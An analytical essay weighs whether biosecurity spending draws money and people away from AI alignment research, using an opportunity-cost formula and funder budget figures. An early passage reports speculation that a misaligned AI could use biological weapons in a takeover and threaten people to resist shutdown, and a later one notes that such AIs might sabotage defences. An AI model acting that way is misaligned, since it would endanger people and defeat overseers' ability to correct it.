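# Does biosecurity spending take money and people from AI alignment research?

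## The objection and the calculation behind it

Biosecurity is the work of preventing dangerous outbreaks and limiting their harm, whether the pathogen comes from nature, a laboratory accident or a weapon. AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is narrower than "AI safety", which also covers policy, security and the training of new people. Biosecurity and alignment have little in common in their methods, but they may well have the same funder. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and also runs a biosecurity programme. Both kinds of grant appeal to people whose main worry is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This overlap leads to the objection that the money and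 talent going into biosecurity measures such as respirators and clean air would have done more good in alignment.

Biosecurity and AI alignment also overlap in the fear that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could use biological weapons in a takeover, seizing control from humanity against its will. Disease makes a poor weapon for a human conqueror because it tends to spread back to whoever releases it, but an AI would not get sick. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, that an AI might gamble on weakening humanity with biological weapons and then attacking the survivors. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the threat alone could give such a system leverage against anyone trying to shut it down. Both acknowledged that this was speculative. Coefficient Giving still included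 harmful use of biotechnology by AI systems themselves among the reasons for its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, along with the more familiar worry that AI will help human attackers. People disagree about how much biosecurity would protect anyone against a hostile AI.

### The hardening plan

Biosecurity hardening means protecting people against any pathogen, so that nobody has to predict which one is coming. Snyder-Beattie's October 2025 post *The Four Pillars* sets out a plan for it. The plan begins with protective equipment, above all elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubbery masks that stop about 99% of incoming particles. If the masks also filter outgoing breath, two wearers get a hundredfold reduction each, or 10,000-fold between them, and Snyder-Beattie thinks that might block even the most contagious disease a human body could spread. People have to take masks off to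 eat and sleep, so the plan also calls for protecting buildings with filtration and germ-killing ultraviolet light or vapours, and for instructions on improvising a clean room from household materials. The third part is detection by metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without looking for a known germ. The aim is to notice a new pathogen when about 0.1% of people have caught it, which leaves roughly a month before half the world has it if infections double every three days. The fourth part is medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. Scientists can only finish these once they know which pathogen they are fighting, and the rest of the plan is meant to give them time to do so.

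Snyder-Beattie estimates that all of this except the medical part would cost under $1 billion and could be finished by the end of 2027. Roughly half of that would buy 30 million respirators for critical workers in the United States. That is less than $17 per mask, while *The Four Pillars* uses $50 as its working price, so the estimate depends heavily on cheap masks. The post mentions overseas manufacturers who claim to make them for under $5, so the lower figure is possible, but it is a forecast. RAND, the American research institute, analysed a similar set of defences in three scenarios (a fast-spreading pathogen, a silent one and one that persists in the environment). It judged that targeted investments could make countries more resilient to some of the gravest risks, at a cost that single governments, and possibly philanthropists, could afford.

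Hardening is only a part of biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that most of his budget was going to prevention, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and guardrails on AI models. An objection to biosecurity spending therefore covers a lot of work that has nothing to do with masks.

### Who makes the objection

People have long doubted this style of defence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* recalls the "AI box" experiments that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ran over a decade ago. Yudkowsky played a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He often succeeded. According to the post, the results may have helped convince the young AI safety community that constraining such a system was a dead end and that effort should go into alignment.

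The post *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them* asks why anyone who expects superintelligence would spend time or money on problems, including pandemics, that an aligned one would solve anyway. It appeared on the forum of effective altruism ("EA"), a movement that tries to work out where donations and careers do the most good. The author would like more time and money to go to AI safety, particularly to having AI systems automate alignment research. A commenter pointed out that even if a disease-curing AI is certain to arrive in five years, children will die of malaria before then, and a donation now could save some of them. Waiting is even riskier with pandemics, since a bad enough one might leave nobody able to finish the alignment work.

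*Longtermists should work on AI*, which Amber Dawn Ace wrote up from Siméon Campos's ideas, defends the complaint about people more fully. It addresses readers who believe that most moral value lies in the future, and argues that even most of those with a biology background should work on AI if they want to maximise their impact. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI is three times as likely as biology to cause extinction. Campos thinks Ord's figure for biology is much too high, because killing nearly everyone wouldn't cause extinction if, as Campos assumes, a thousand survivors could rebuild. The piece also argues that AI has an enormous upside that pandemic prevention lacks, and that the field has room for many sorts of people, from project managers to novelists, so Campos expects few people to be unsuited to it.

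In the comments, Campos put numbers on the claim, assuming a 10% chance of extinction from AI and that only one in ten collapses of civilisation would be permanent. A 5% chance of a biological collapse this century would then mean a 0.5% chance of permanent loss, a twentieth of the AI figure. By this reasoning, about a twentieth of longtermists should work on something other than AI, and biology would have to be more dangerous than these numbers assume to justify a larger share.

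Campos thinks biological extinction is unlikely partly because metagenomic sequencing should catch a stealthy virus before it has infected everyone. But that sequencing is the detection part of the hardening plan, and somebody has to build it. If everyone took the advice to work on AI, there would be one less reason to accept the low estimate of biological risk.

Neither of these posts is aimed at hardening. The objection to respirators and clean air in particular is mostly implicit in rankings of causes that put AI first and leave readers to infer where the next dollar should go. The debate over *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) comes closer to the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs take over, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had replied that defensive technology could make such a takeover much harder. Kokotajlo answered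 that with superintelligence the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, because misaligned ones could outthink or sabotage the defences. His answer gives a reason to think a biosecurity dollar buys less protection against AI than it seems to, but it leaves open whether that dollar would otherwise have gone to alignment.

Some people make the opposite complaint. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* suggests that too many people may have moved into AI alignment and too few into biosecurity. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Snyder-Beattie's, partly agreed in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (October 2025). Cotra considers AI a much larger risk, but thinks a number of generalists working on AI safety and policy should probably switch to biosecurity. Generalists here are people whose main skills are running projects, operations, writing or analysis, rather than a technical specialty.

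### The calculation

The opportunity cost of spending money or time on something is the value of its best alternative use. This is simple to apply to a donor who has decided how much to give but not where to give it. If alignment is the best alternative, the opportunity cost of giving to biosecurity is whatever alignment would have achieved with the same money.

The claim that biosecurity *takes* money from alignment is a different one, because it concerns what would in fact have happened to the money, and money often fails to go to its best use. A billionaire who pays for respirators might otherwise have bought a football club. To work out whether alignment, or the world, is worse off for the respirators, four quantities are enough:

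- *b* is the value of a marginal biosecurity dollar. A marginal dollar is the next dollar spent, whose effect can differ greatly from the average of those already spent.
- *a* is the value of a marginal alignment dollar.
- *c* is the value of a marginal dollar in whatever other use the money might have had.
- *d* is the displacement share, the fraction of each biosecurity dollar that would otherwise have gone to alignment research.

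The unit of value doesn't matter as long as it is the same for *a*, *b* and *c*. Reduction in existential risk per dollar is the natural choice here, and *b* should count every way in which biosecurity lowers that risk, including any effect on an AI's chances of takeover. Then

net effect of a biosecurity dollar = *b* − *d*·*a* − (1 − *d*)·*c*

The dollar does *b* worth of good. Otherwise, a fraction *d* of it would have done good at the rate *a*, and the remaining 1 − *d* at the rate *c*, so the net gain is *b* − *d*·*a* − (1 − *d*)·*c*. If the remainder would have gone to football clubs, or to anything else with little bearing on existential risk, *c* is close to zero and the last term can be ignored. The net gain is then approximately *b* − *d*·*a*, which is negative only if *d* is greater than *b*/*a*.

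Suppose an alignment dollar is worth three biosecurity dollars, so that *a* = 3*b* and the threshold is one third. A donor puts $1 million into respirators, and a fifth of it would otherwise have gone to alignment. Alignment loses $200,000, which is worth $600,000 of biosecurity spending. The net gain is equivalent to $400,000 of biosecurity spending, or +0.4*b* per dollar. If half the money would otherwise have gone to alignment, alignment loses $500,000, which is worth $1.5 million of biosecurity spending. The net loss is then equivalent to $500,000 of biosecurity spending, or −0.5*b* per dollar. The two cases use the same estimates of what each field achieves and differ only in the displacement share.

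| Value of an alignment dollar | Break-even displacement share | Net effect at *d* = 0.2 | Net effect at *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* | 100% | +0.8*b* | +0.5*b* |
| *a* = 2*b* | 50% | +0.6*b* | 0 |
| *a* = 3*b* | 33% | +0.4*b* | −0.5*b* |
| *a* = 10*b* | 10% | −1.0*b* | −4.0*b* |

*Illustrative values, with c = 0.*

So the objection needs two premises. The first is that alignment work achieves more at the margin than biosecurity work. This is necessary because *d* can't exceed 100%, and the threshold *b*/*a* is below 100% only when *a* is larger than *b*. The second is that displacement is high enough to cross that threshold. A ranking of causes compares the value of the fields but doesn't measure displacement.

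The share of biosecurity money that must come out of alignment to make the spending a net loss depends on how much more valuable alignment work is. Campos and Ace argue in *Longtermists should work on AI* that the returns to AI work are so large that they stay far ahead even after diminishing. If that means a factor of 100, a share of about 1% would be enough, and it would be hard to show that the true share is lower. If the factor is 1.5, two thirds of the money would have to come out of alignment, which is a much bolder claim about how donors behave.

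For the donor who hasn't named a recipient on the cheque, *d* is 1, because that donor has already decided to give the money to one field or the other. The net effect is then *b* − *a*, so the only remaining question is which field does more with the next dollar. Advice to an undecided donor ("give to alignment") can therefore be right while a general complaint about biosecurity ("it drains alignment") is wrong, because the complaint also requires that biosecurity spending takes money from alignment.

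Setting *c* to zero favors biosecurity. If the money had other good uses, the break-even share is (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*), which is lower. With *a* = 3*b* and other uses half as valuable as biosecurity, it falls from a third to a fifth. If other uses are exactly as valuable as biosecurity, any displacement produces a net loss. This doesn't support the objection as usually put, though, because the more of the loss comes from giving up other uses, the less it has to do with alignment.

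### Why averages mislead

The sizes of the two risks are not enough to determine *a* and *b*. Cotra puts existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%, which makes the AI risk between 7 and 30 times as large. If the values per dollar had the same ratio, a displacement share of about 15% would be enough for net harm at the bottom of that range, and about 3% at the top. But Cotra gave these estimates while recommending that some people move to biosecurity, and the recommendation is consistent with them.

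The size of a problem determines how much good can be done in total, but the effect of the next dollar also depends on how much of the cheap and obvious work has already been funded. A standard model assumes that each doubling of a field's spending does the same amount of good, so that total value is *k*·ln(*x*), where *x* is spending and *k* stands for the size and tractability of the problem. The marginal dollar is then worth *k*/*x*. If *k* is ten times as large for alignment and alignment also gets ten times the money, the next dollar does equal good in either field. If alignment gets only twice the money, its next dollar does five times as much good. Neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its size, enters through *x*. Snyder-Beattie made the same kind of argument to 80,000 Hours when Wiblin asked why he had not chosen AI. He said that biological risk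 is smaller by perhaps a factor of ten, but tractable, and so neglected that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on strategies for the worst cases.

Campos's calculation also depends heavily on its stated assumption that returns are linear for the first few thousand people, meaning that each newcomer adds as much as the one before. Taken strictly, that assumption would send nobody into biosecurity, because if the first person does more good in AI, so does every later one. Under the logarithmic model, the best split is in proportion to risk, nineteen to one, and once the fields are staffed in that proportion, the next person does equal good in either.

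The returns to real spending don't follow a smooth curve. For respirators, the studies behind *The Four Pillars* put the number of Americans who would need protection, to keep power, water and hospitals running, at anywhere from 12 to 45 million. If the true number is 30 million, a stockpile of 10 million would save many of the people wearing the respirators but might not keep the country running. The dollars that complete the stockpile would be worth far more than the average, and the dollars after that far less. Alignment research is limited by its absorptive capacity, which is how much money a field can spend in a year without a steep fall in quality. Once a field reaches that limit, its next dollar can be worth very little, even if the average is high. Biosecurity has limits of this kind too. According to *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, the field has a plan and available funding but lacks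 entrepreneurial people to carry out big projects. If that's right, *b* is modest for a dollar and large for the right recruit.

Cotra, who took the biological risk figures largely from Snyder-Beattie, guessed that the 1–3% range excludes misaligned AIs using biological weapons as part of a takeover. If so, a value of *b* taken from that range would be somewhat too low.

### The same sum for working hours

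The formula also applies to people, with hours in place of dollars. Now *b* is the value of an hour a person spends on biosecurity, *a* is the value of an hour the same person would spend on alignment research, and *d* is the fraction of their biosecurity hours that would otherwise have gone to alignment research. The value of an hour depends on who works it, whereas a dollar buys the same amount of computing time whoever gave it. For a mechanical engineer who is excellent at designing respirators but of little use in machine learning, *a* is low even if alignment is the most valuable field in the world.

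Some people do choose between the two fields. *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI Alignment over bio* is an interview with a researcher who quit a job after becoming convinced of existential risks, then seriously investigated whether a background in biology made biosecurity the better option before choosing alignment. If Bloom had chosen biosecurity, nearly every hour of that work would have come out of alignment research, a displacement share of close to 100% for that one career.

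The generalists Cotra has in mind are harder to classify, and the narrow definition of alignment research matters here. Someone who leaves an AI policy job for a respirator project takes no hours from alignment research, so *d* is zero. But their policy work was also useful, so *c* can no longer be set to zero. Let alignment be worth 3*b* an hour and AI policy 2*b*. If a fifth of the hours that biosecurity gains would have gone to alignment research and the rest to AI policy, the net effect is *b* − 0.6*b* − 1.6*b*, or −1.2*b*, and most of the loss comes from policy. If AI policy is so crowded that another generalist adds only 0.2*b* an hour, the net effect is +0.24*b*.

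## How AI-safety funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving publishes yearly totals for both AI safety and biosecurity, and its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the figures for 2024 to 2026. The author is almost certainly Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, because the author is in charge of grantmaking in both fields and the staff page *Emily Oehlsen* lists that as Oehlsen's job. The post probably dates from around 9 September 2026, judging by *Project Tailwind*, the organisation's web page for a call for new AI safety organisations that the post launched.

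| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (projection for the full year) | over $150 million (so far) | not like for like |

*Coefficient Giving's commitments. "AI safety" here means technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which is the work of bringing people and organisations into the field.*

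Both budgets a little more than doubled in 2025, so the balance between them hardly moved.

### Reading the 2026 figures

The two 2026 figures cover different periods. The AI figure is a projection to the end of December, while the biosecurity figure is a running count that stops around the start of September. Dividing the AI figure by the biosecurity figure gives 6.7 to 1, which looks like a shift towards AI. If biosecurity grants kept coming at the same monthly rate, they would reach about $225 million by the end of the year. The ratio would then be 4.4 to 1 if AI came in at exactly $1 billion, which would be a shift towards biosecurity.

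I wouldn't put much weight on either number, because grants don't arrive at a steady rate. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity spending has also been hard to predict. In its *Request for proposals biosecurity*, which closed in May, Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026, but it had passed $150 million with about four months of the year left.

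A single grant can make a large difference to these totals. In July 2026 Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, announced $160 million for alignment research, about as much as Coefficient Giving's biosecurity total for the year to September. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up work on the theory of alignment and to test ideas in experiments. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the funding his organisation's biggest technical AI safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

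Resolution may not receive the full $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The base alone is about 70% of the biosecurity total. It includes a small budget for grants to others, partly for alignment research.

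The table also includes promised money, which can take years to pay out. Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is due to get $68 million over three years. If Coefficient Giving records the full amount of such grants when it makes them, the jump from $351 million to over $1 billion overstates how fast annual spending is growing.

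That might explain why its public statements don't quite add up. Berger said the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Roughly half of that was for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. This leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and everything else, but the AI portfolio alone was supposed to exceed $1 billion. Perhaps Berger was rounding, or was counting payments while Oehlsen was counting commitments.

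Biosecurity is a fairly small item in Coefficient Giving's budget, and global health is a much larger one. The Next Web reported in September that Coefficient Giving had described its 2026 increase for GiveWell's charities as a one-off. By the end of November, it had promised them another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Global health funding is the largest sum at Coefficient Giving that could in principle have gone to alignment.

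Some money may flow from AI and biosecurity to malaria. Coefficient Giving invests in both fields as well as making grants, and it has promised future equity from those investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company OpenAI, is harder to fit into the comparison because it funds biosecurity and alignment from the same programme. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. According to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), this would cover life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and AI Resilience, the programme that includes both biosecurity and the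 safety of AI models.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs AI Resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he named its four initial areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. The biological part largely overlaps with the hardening plan and adds measures to keep dangerous materials and expertise away from attackers. The model safety part includes alignment research, independent testing of AI systems and ways to check that they are safe once in use.

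Zaremba also explained that the programme is so broad because he now considers alignment only one part of making AI go well. The early OpenAI team thought it was the main part. His view directly conflicts with that of people who would like biosecurity money to go to alignment.

The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI Resilience grants when Zaremba wrote, but Zaremba did not say how the money was split between the four areas. A rough estimate for the whole programme in 2026 is $250 million, which should not all be counted as either alignment or biosecurity funding.

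The foundation made an early grant of $17.2 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that runs metagenomic sequencing on wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes plans to use the money to cut the time from collecting a sample to getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, process more samples, and collect swabs in three more cities. SecureBio also has a team that tests AI models for biological risks, but it can spend the grant only on detection, so the grant is easy to classify as biosecurity. If Zaremba's $130 million total includes this grant, it accounts for at most 13% of the money and gives little evidence of where the rest went.

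The foundation has other large programmes besides AI Resilience. Its first life-science grants, announced in April, came to $100 million. It then added more than $125 million for public scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). So here too, known spending is higher on medical research than on biosecurity.

OpenAI makes grants as a company, separately from its foundation. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to…* covered a company grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, for a project on sharing information about biological risks from AI. The grant was small. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in total for 14 projects, or about $71,000 each on average, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Most of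 the projects had nothing to do with biology. The company has given far more to outside alignment research, including $7.5 million to a fund called The Alignment Project, announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

### The smaller funders

Most of the remaining funders favour AI, but the figures for them are rougher. Some come from the funders' own plans, and others are estimates pieced together from public statements.

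| Funder | AI safety in 2025 | AI safety in 2026 | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million (estimate) | no published split |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million (mostly AI) | $20–40 million (plan, mostly AI) | a minority of grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30 million (estimate) | $100 million (plan) | not a stated priority |
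| Schmidt Sciences | about $10 million | about $20 million (estimate) | no published split |
| Long-Term Future Fund | no recent total | about $3 million (estimate) | no published split |
| Sentinel Bio | none | none | its whole purpose |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The $350 million estimate for 2026 assumes the second half of the year would match the first. The estimate could easily be wrong by $100 million, which is more than Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity in 2025.

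The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Most of its grants are for reducing existential risk from AI, so biosecurity can have received only a minority of a fairly small sum. Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits and off-switches, which fall under AI safety but are not alignment research.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. Much of this work is also outside alignment in the narrow sense. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has an AI safety research programme within a larger AI portfolio focused more on using and advancing AI. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, typically between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects. Its figure is among the least reliable in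 the table because it hasn't published a payout report in a long time.

Sentinel Bio exists to prevent catastrophic pandemics and has no alignment budget for its biosecurity grants to take money from. Its donors might have given to alignment instead, but its accounts couldn't show that.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of the AI money from the funders listed so far. If the 2026 estimates are about right, its share will fall below 60% even though its spending will nearly triple, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing so quickly. The ratio of about 5.5 to 1 therefore applies to a shrinking share of the funding, and neither Longview nor the OpenAI Foundation publishes a comparable ratio.

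Adding up the rows would also count some money twice, because some of these funders give to one another or pass on each other's money. They often support the same organisations. For example, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were among the main backers of the AI safety lab FAR.AI in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

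### Problems with the labels

The objection is about alignment research and hardening, but funders report "AI safety" and "biosecurity", which are both much broader.

Coefficient Giving's AI column includes security and fieldbuilding as well as alignment research. It recently granted the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to set up an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That may eventually produce a lot of alignment research, but for now it is mostly recruitment. Redwood's work on controlling AI is a borderline case, since a lab can try to contain a misaligned system without making it better aligned. No published figure covers alignment research alone. If it received half of the 2025 AI total, it got 2.7 times as much as biosecurity, and if it received a fifth, the two got about the same amount.

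It is unclear which grants count as AI spending. Public grants from the two Coefficient Giving funds that pay for most of its AI work total about $400 million for 2025, compared with the $351 million in Oehlsen's post. Policy grants might explain the gap, but that is a guess. Some grants are also unpublished, and nobody outside the organisation knows their total.

Biosecurity grants are just as mixed. Open Philanthropy's 2024 and 2025 grants in its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* category include $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks for fellowships, policy and running costs, and $4.6 million to a bipartisan commission on biodefence. A University of Pretoria study of germ-killing ultraviolet light, which is much closer to what people mean by hardening, got about $755,000. These are only a few grants, but they fit with Snyder-Beattie's statement to 80,000 Hours that most of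 the biosecurity budget was going to prevention. If that held for 2025 as a whole, hardening got less than $33 million, and the total in the AI column was more than ten times as large.

Some biosecurity money also pays for guardrails on AI models, which protect against human misuse rather than misalignment. Some AI-safety money, in turn, goes to biosecurity work. Coefficient Giving once gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how well groups of experts do on a virology test for AI models, and filed the grant under risks from AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. The Hewlett Foundation is paying $3.4 million for a study of whether AI models' scores on biology tests reflect what people can do in a real laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). I don't see a principled way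 to count that study as only biosecurity or only AI safety.

Cash totals also leave out gifts of computing power. The OpenAI Foundation is building a team to supply its grantees with computing power and access to AI models, according to its job listing *Program Officer, AI Resources*. OpenAI and Anthropic are already contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access, rather than cash, to a new British biosecurity laboratory (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). These credits aren't cash that a company could have given to an alignment nonprofit instead, although it could have offered the nonprofit the same credits.

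The largest gap in the figures is probably AI companies' own spending on alignment. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety research but gives no amount. The companies' joint efforts with philanthropists are small compared with the budgets above. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several foundations and Tallinn, had just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

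This matters because the value of the next dollar depends on everyone's spending. Suppose, in the logarithmic model, that alignment is ten times as important as biosecurity once tractability is included. If alignment had 5.4 times the money, its next dollar would do about 1.9 times as much good, and biosecurity spending would cause a net loss only if more than 54% of it came out of alignment (assuming the rest had no other good use). If the companies then spent another $351 million on alignment, the ratio of money would double to 10.8 to 1. The next alignment dollar would be worth slightly less than the next biosecurity dollar, so biosecurity spending would not cause a net loss even if all of it came out of alignment. Company research may be a poor substitute for independent work, in which case it should count for less. Government spending on biosecurity would make a net loss more likely,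 because it would lower the value of the next biosecurity dollar.

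## Whether a biosecurity dollar would otherwise fund alignment

Whether a biosecurity dollar would otherwise have funded alignment depends mostly on how the funder sets its budgets. Budget totals don't show this because they record only where money went.

### How one grant crowds out another

In the simplest arrangement, the funder's evaluators divide a fixed pot in each round. Suppose the pot is $100 million, and they plan to give $50 million to alignment, $30 million to AI policy and $20 million to biosecurity. If they then add $10 million to biosecurity and cut the other two in proportion, alignment loses $6.25 million, so the displacement share is 62.5%. With proportional cuts, the displacement share equals alignment's share of the non-biosecurity money. It reaches 100% only when the pot funds just alignment and biosecurity.

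The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably comes closest to a direct tradeoff between biosecurity and alignment, since it hires temporary evaluators who spend a month or two deciding how to divide its grants. But its planned total for 2026 is a range, so strong biosecurity applications could raise the total instead of reducing other grants. The fund also makes AI grants outside alignment research, so less than the full biosecurity dollar would otherwise go to alignment.

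Other funders give each programme its own budget. A biosecurity officer with $65 million to spend can't send it to alignment, so the displacement share is zero until the funder resets the budgets and the programmes compete for the same money again. Sentinel Bio funds only biosecurity, so it never divides money between the two.

Biosecurity and AI model safety are two of the four areas in one of the OpenAI Foundation's programmes, which Zaremba runs. If Zaremba took a dollar from biosecurity and split it evenly between the other three areas, a third would go to model safety, and only part of that to alignment research. Even this may overstate how much biosecurity now takes from alignment. Zaremba expects the foundation to spend $25 billion on AI Resilience and life sciences in the years ahead. The $130 million in resilience grants it was finalising is about half a percent of that, so it has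 little need to turn down alignment proposals to fund biosecurity.

The third arrangement is a quality threshold, or "bar". The funder estimates how much good each proposal would do per dollar, funds everything above the bar and saves the rest of its money. If it has plenty saved, another biosecurity grant displaces nothing this year. But the grant leaves less money for later, so the funder eventually has to raise the bar slightly and turn down grants that would have just cleared the old one. The displacement share is alignment's share of those grants.

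Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had to be more selective about its longtermist grants in 2022 and 2023. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained that it had raised its bar for funding because Meta's share price had fallen and because it had more opportunities to choose from. It would fund a smaller percentage of them and give some projects less than before. The earlier pause on new commitments had covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism together. So when money was short, a good biosecurity proposal could make it harder for an alignment proposal to get funded.

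In 2025, 84% of the money Coefficient Giving committed to the two fields went to AI safety. If grants close to the funding bar had the same mix, and alignment research made up between a fifth and a half of the AI money, the displacement share would be between 17% and 42%. This is a guess, because nobody outside the organisation knows the mix near the bar. The share would be lower if biosecurity spending also displaced some global health grants. The range includes one third, which is the break-even share if an alignment dollar does three times as much good as a biosecurity dollar.

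But a funder with a minimum bar for grants drops its least promising ones first, so *a* in the formula is the value of an alignment grant that barely qualified. That could be far below the value of a typical one. If the biosecurity proposal cleared the same bar, the funder judged it at least as good as anything it displaces, and the net effect can be negative only if the funder misjudged one of the two. Someone who objects that Coefficient Giving's respirator grants take money from alignment is therefore disagreeing with its grantmakers about what respirators and alignment grants achieve.

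### Money or people

All of this assumes that money limits alignment grants, but Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is its main constraint on scaling up. Its AI grantmakers have described money going unspent for another year because nobody was free to investigate where it should go. They expect a new colleague to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. They extended the application deadline for their spring 2026 hiring round because too few people had applied.

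The Counterfactual, a blog that argues for much more political spending on AI safety, estimates that the AI safety field has roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers. It quotes Julian Hazell, who described a year in which Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants, while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had been running out of good projects, the extra grants should have been worse. The team was judging its own grants, and it may take years to find out whether it was right. Still, this is what we would expect if the team had been short of investigators rather than money.

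Suppose a funder can afford $1.2 billion of grants above its bar but only has enough staff to investigate $1 billion of AI grants. If a separate team spends $50 million on respirators, the AI total is still $1 billion, so the displacement share for that year is zero. The funder has $150 million left over instead of $200 million, so alignment might lose some funding later. Coefficient Giving thinks a dollar now is worth more to an organisation than a dollar in two years, because hiring and planning take time. By that reasoning, losing the money later would harm alignment less than losing it now.

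The example assumes separate teams, but attention is partly shared because the same president oversees both fields at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has reduced the burden on senior staff, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its investigator. Hiring is a bigger problem, because a generalist who joins the biosecurity team instead of the AI team might leave $30 million of AI grants unmade that year. If that person makes $20 million in biosecurity grants, AI safety misses out on $1.50 for every biosecurity dollar. The unspent AI money remains available for later grants, and much of it would have gone to things other than alignment research, but a displacement share measured only in dollars would leave out the delay.

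Sceptics doubt that the shortage is this severe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars quickly, and five established safety organisations that could each use another $10 million are easy to name. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have replied that such organisations can have funding gaps because they are waiting for a grant investigator, want to depend less on one funder, or could do useful work with the money but not enough to meet the funding bar. More biosecurity spending could directly hurt only the last kind, by raising the bar. The five gaps total $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

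### The wealth from AI shares

The shortage of grantmakers could get much worse, because shareholders in AI companies have promised to give away enormous sums. The best-known estimate, in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Adding the wealth promised by Anthropic's founders and employees brings the total to roughly $370 billion. A 10% annual payout would be about $37 billion.

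Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has used a figure of $40 billion a year, but this isn't independent support. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes it as essentially a restatement of Ransohoff's model, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* also credits Ransohoff with the $370 billion. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* starts from perhaps $400 billion and considers a 10% payout plausible. It says outcomes could vary much more than a single number suggests, because they all depend on the value of two companies. Ransohoff's annual figure approaches $100 billion if valuations double and donors pay out faster.

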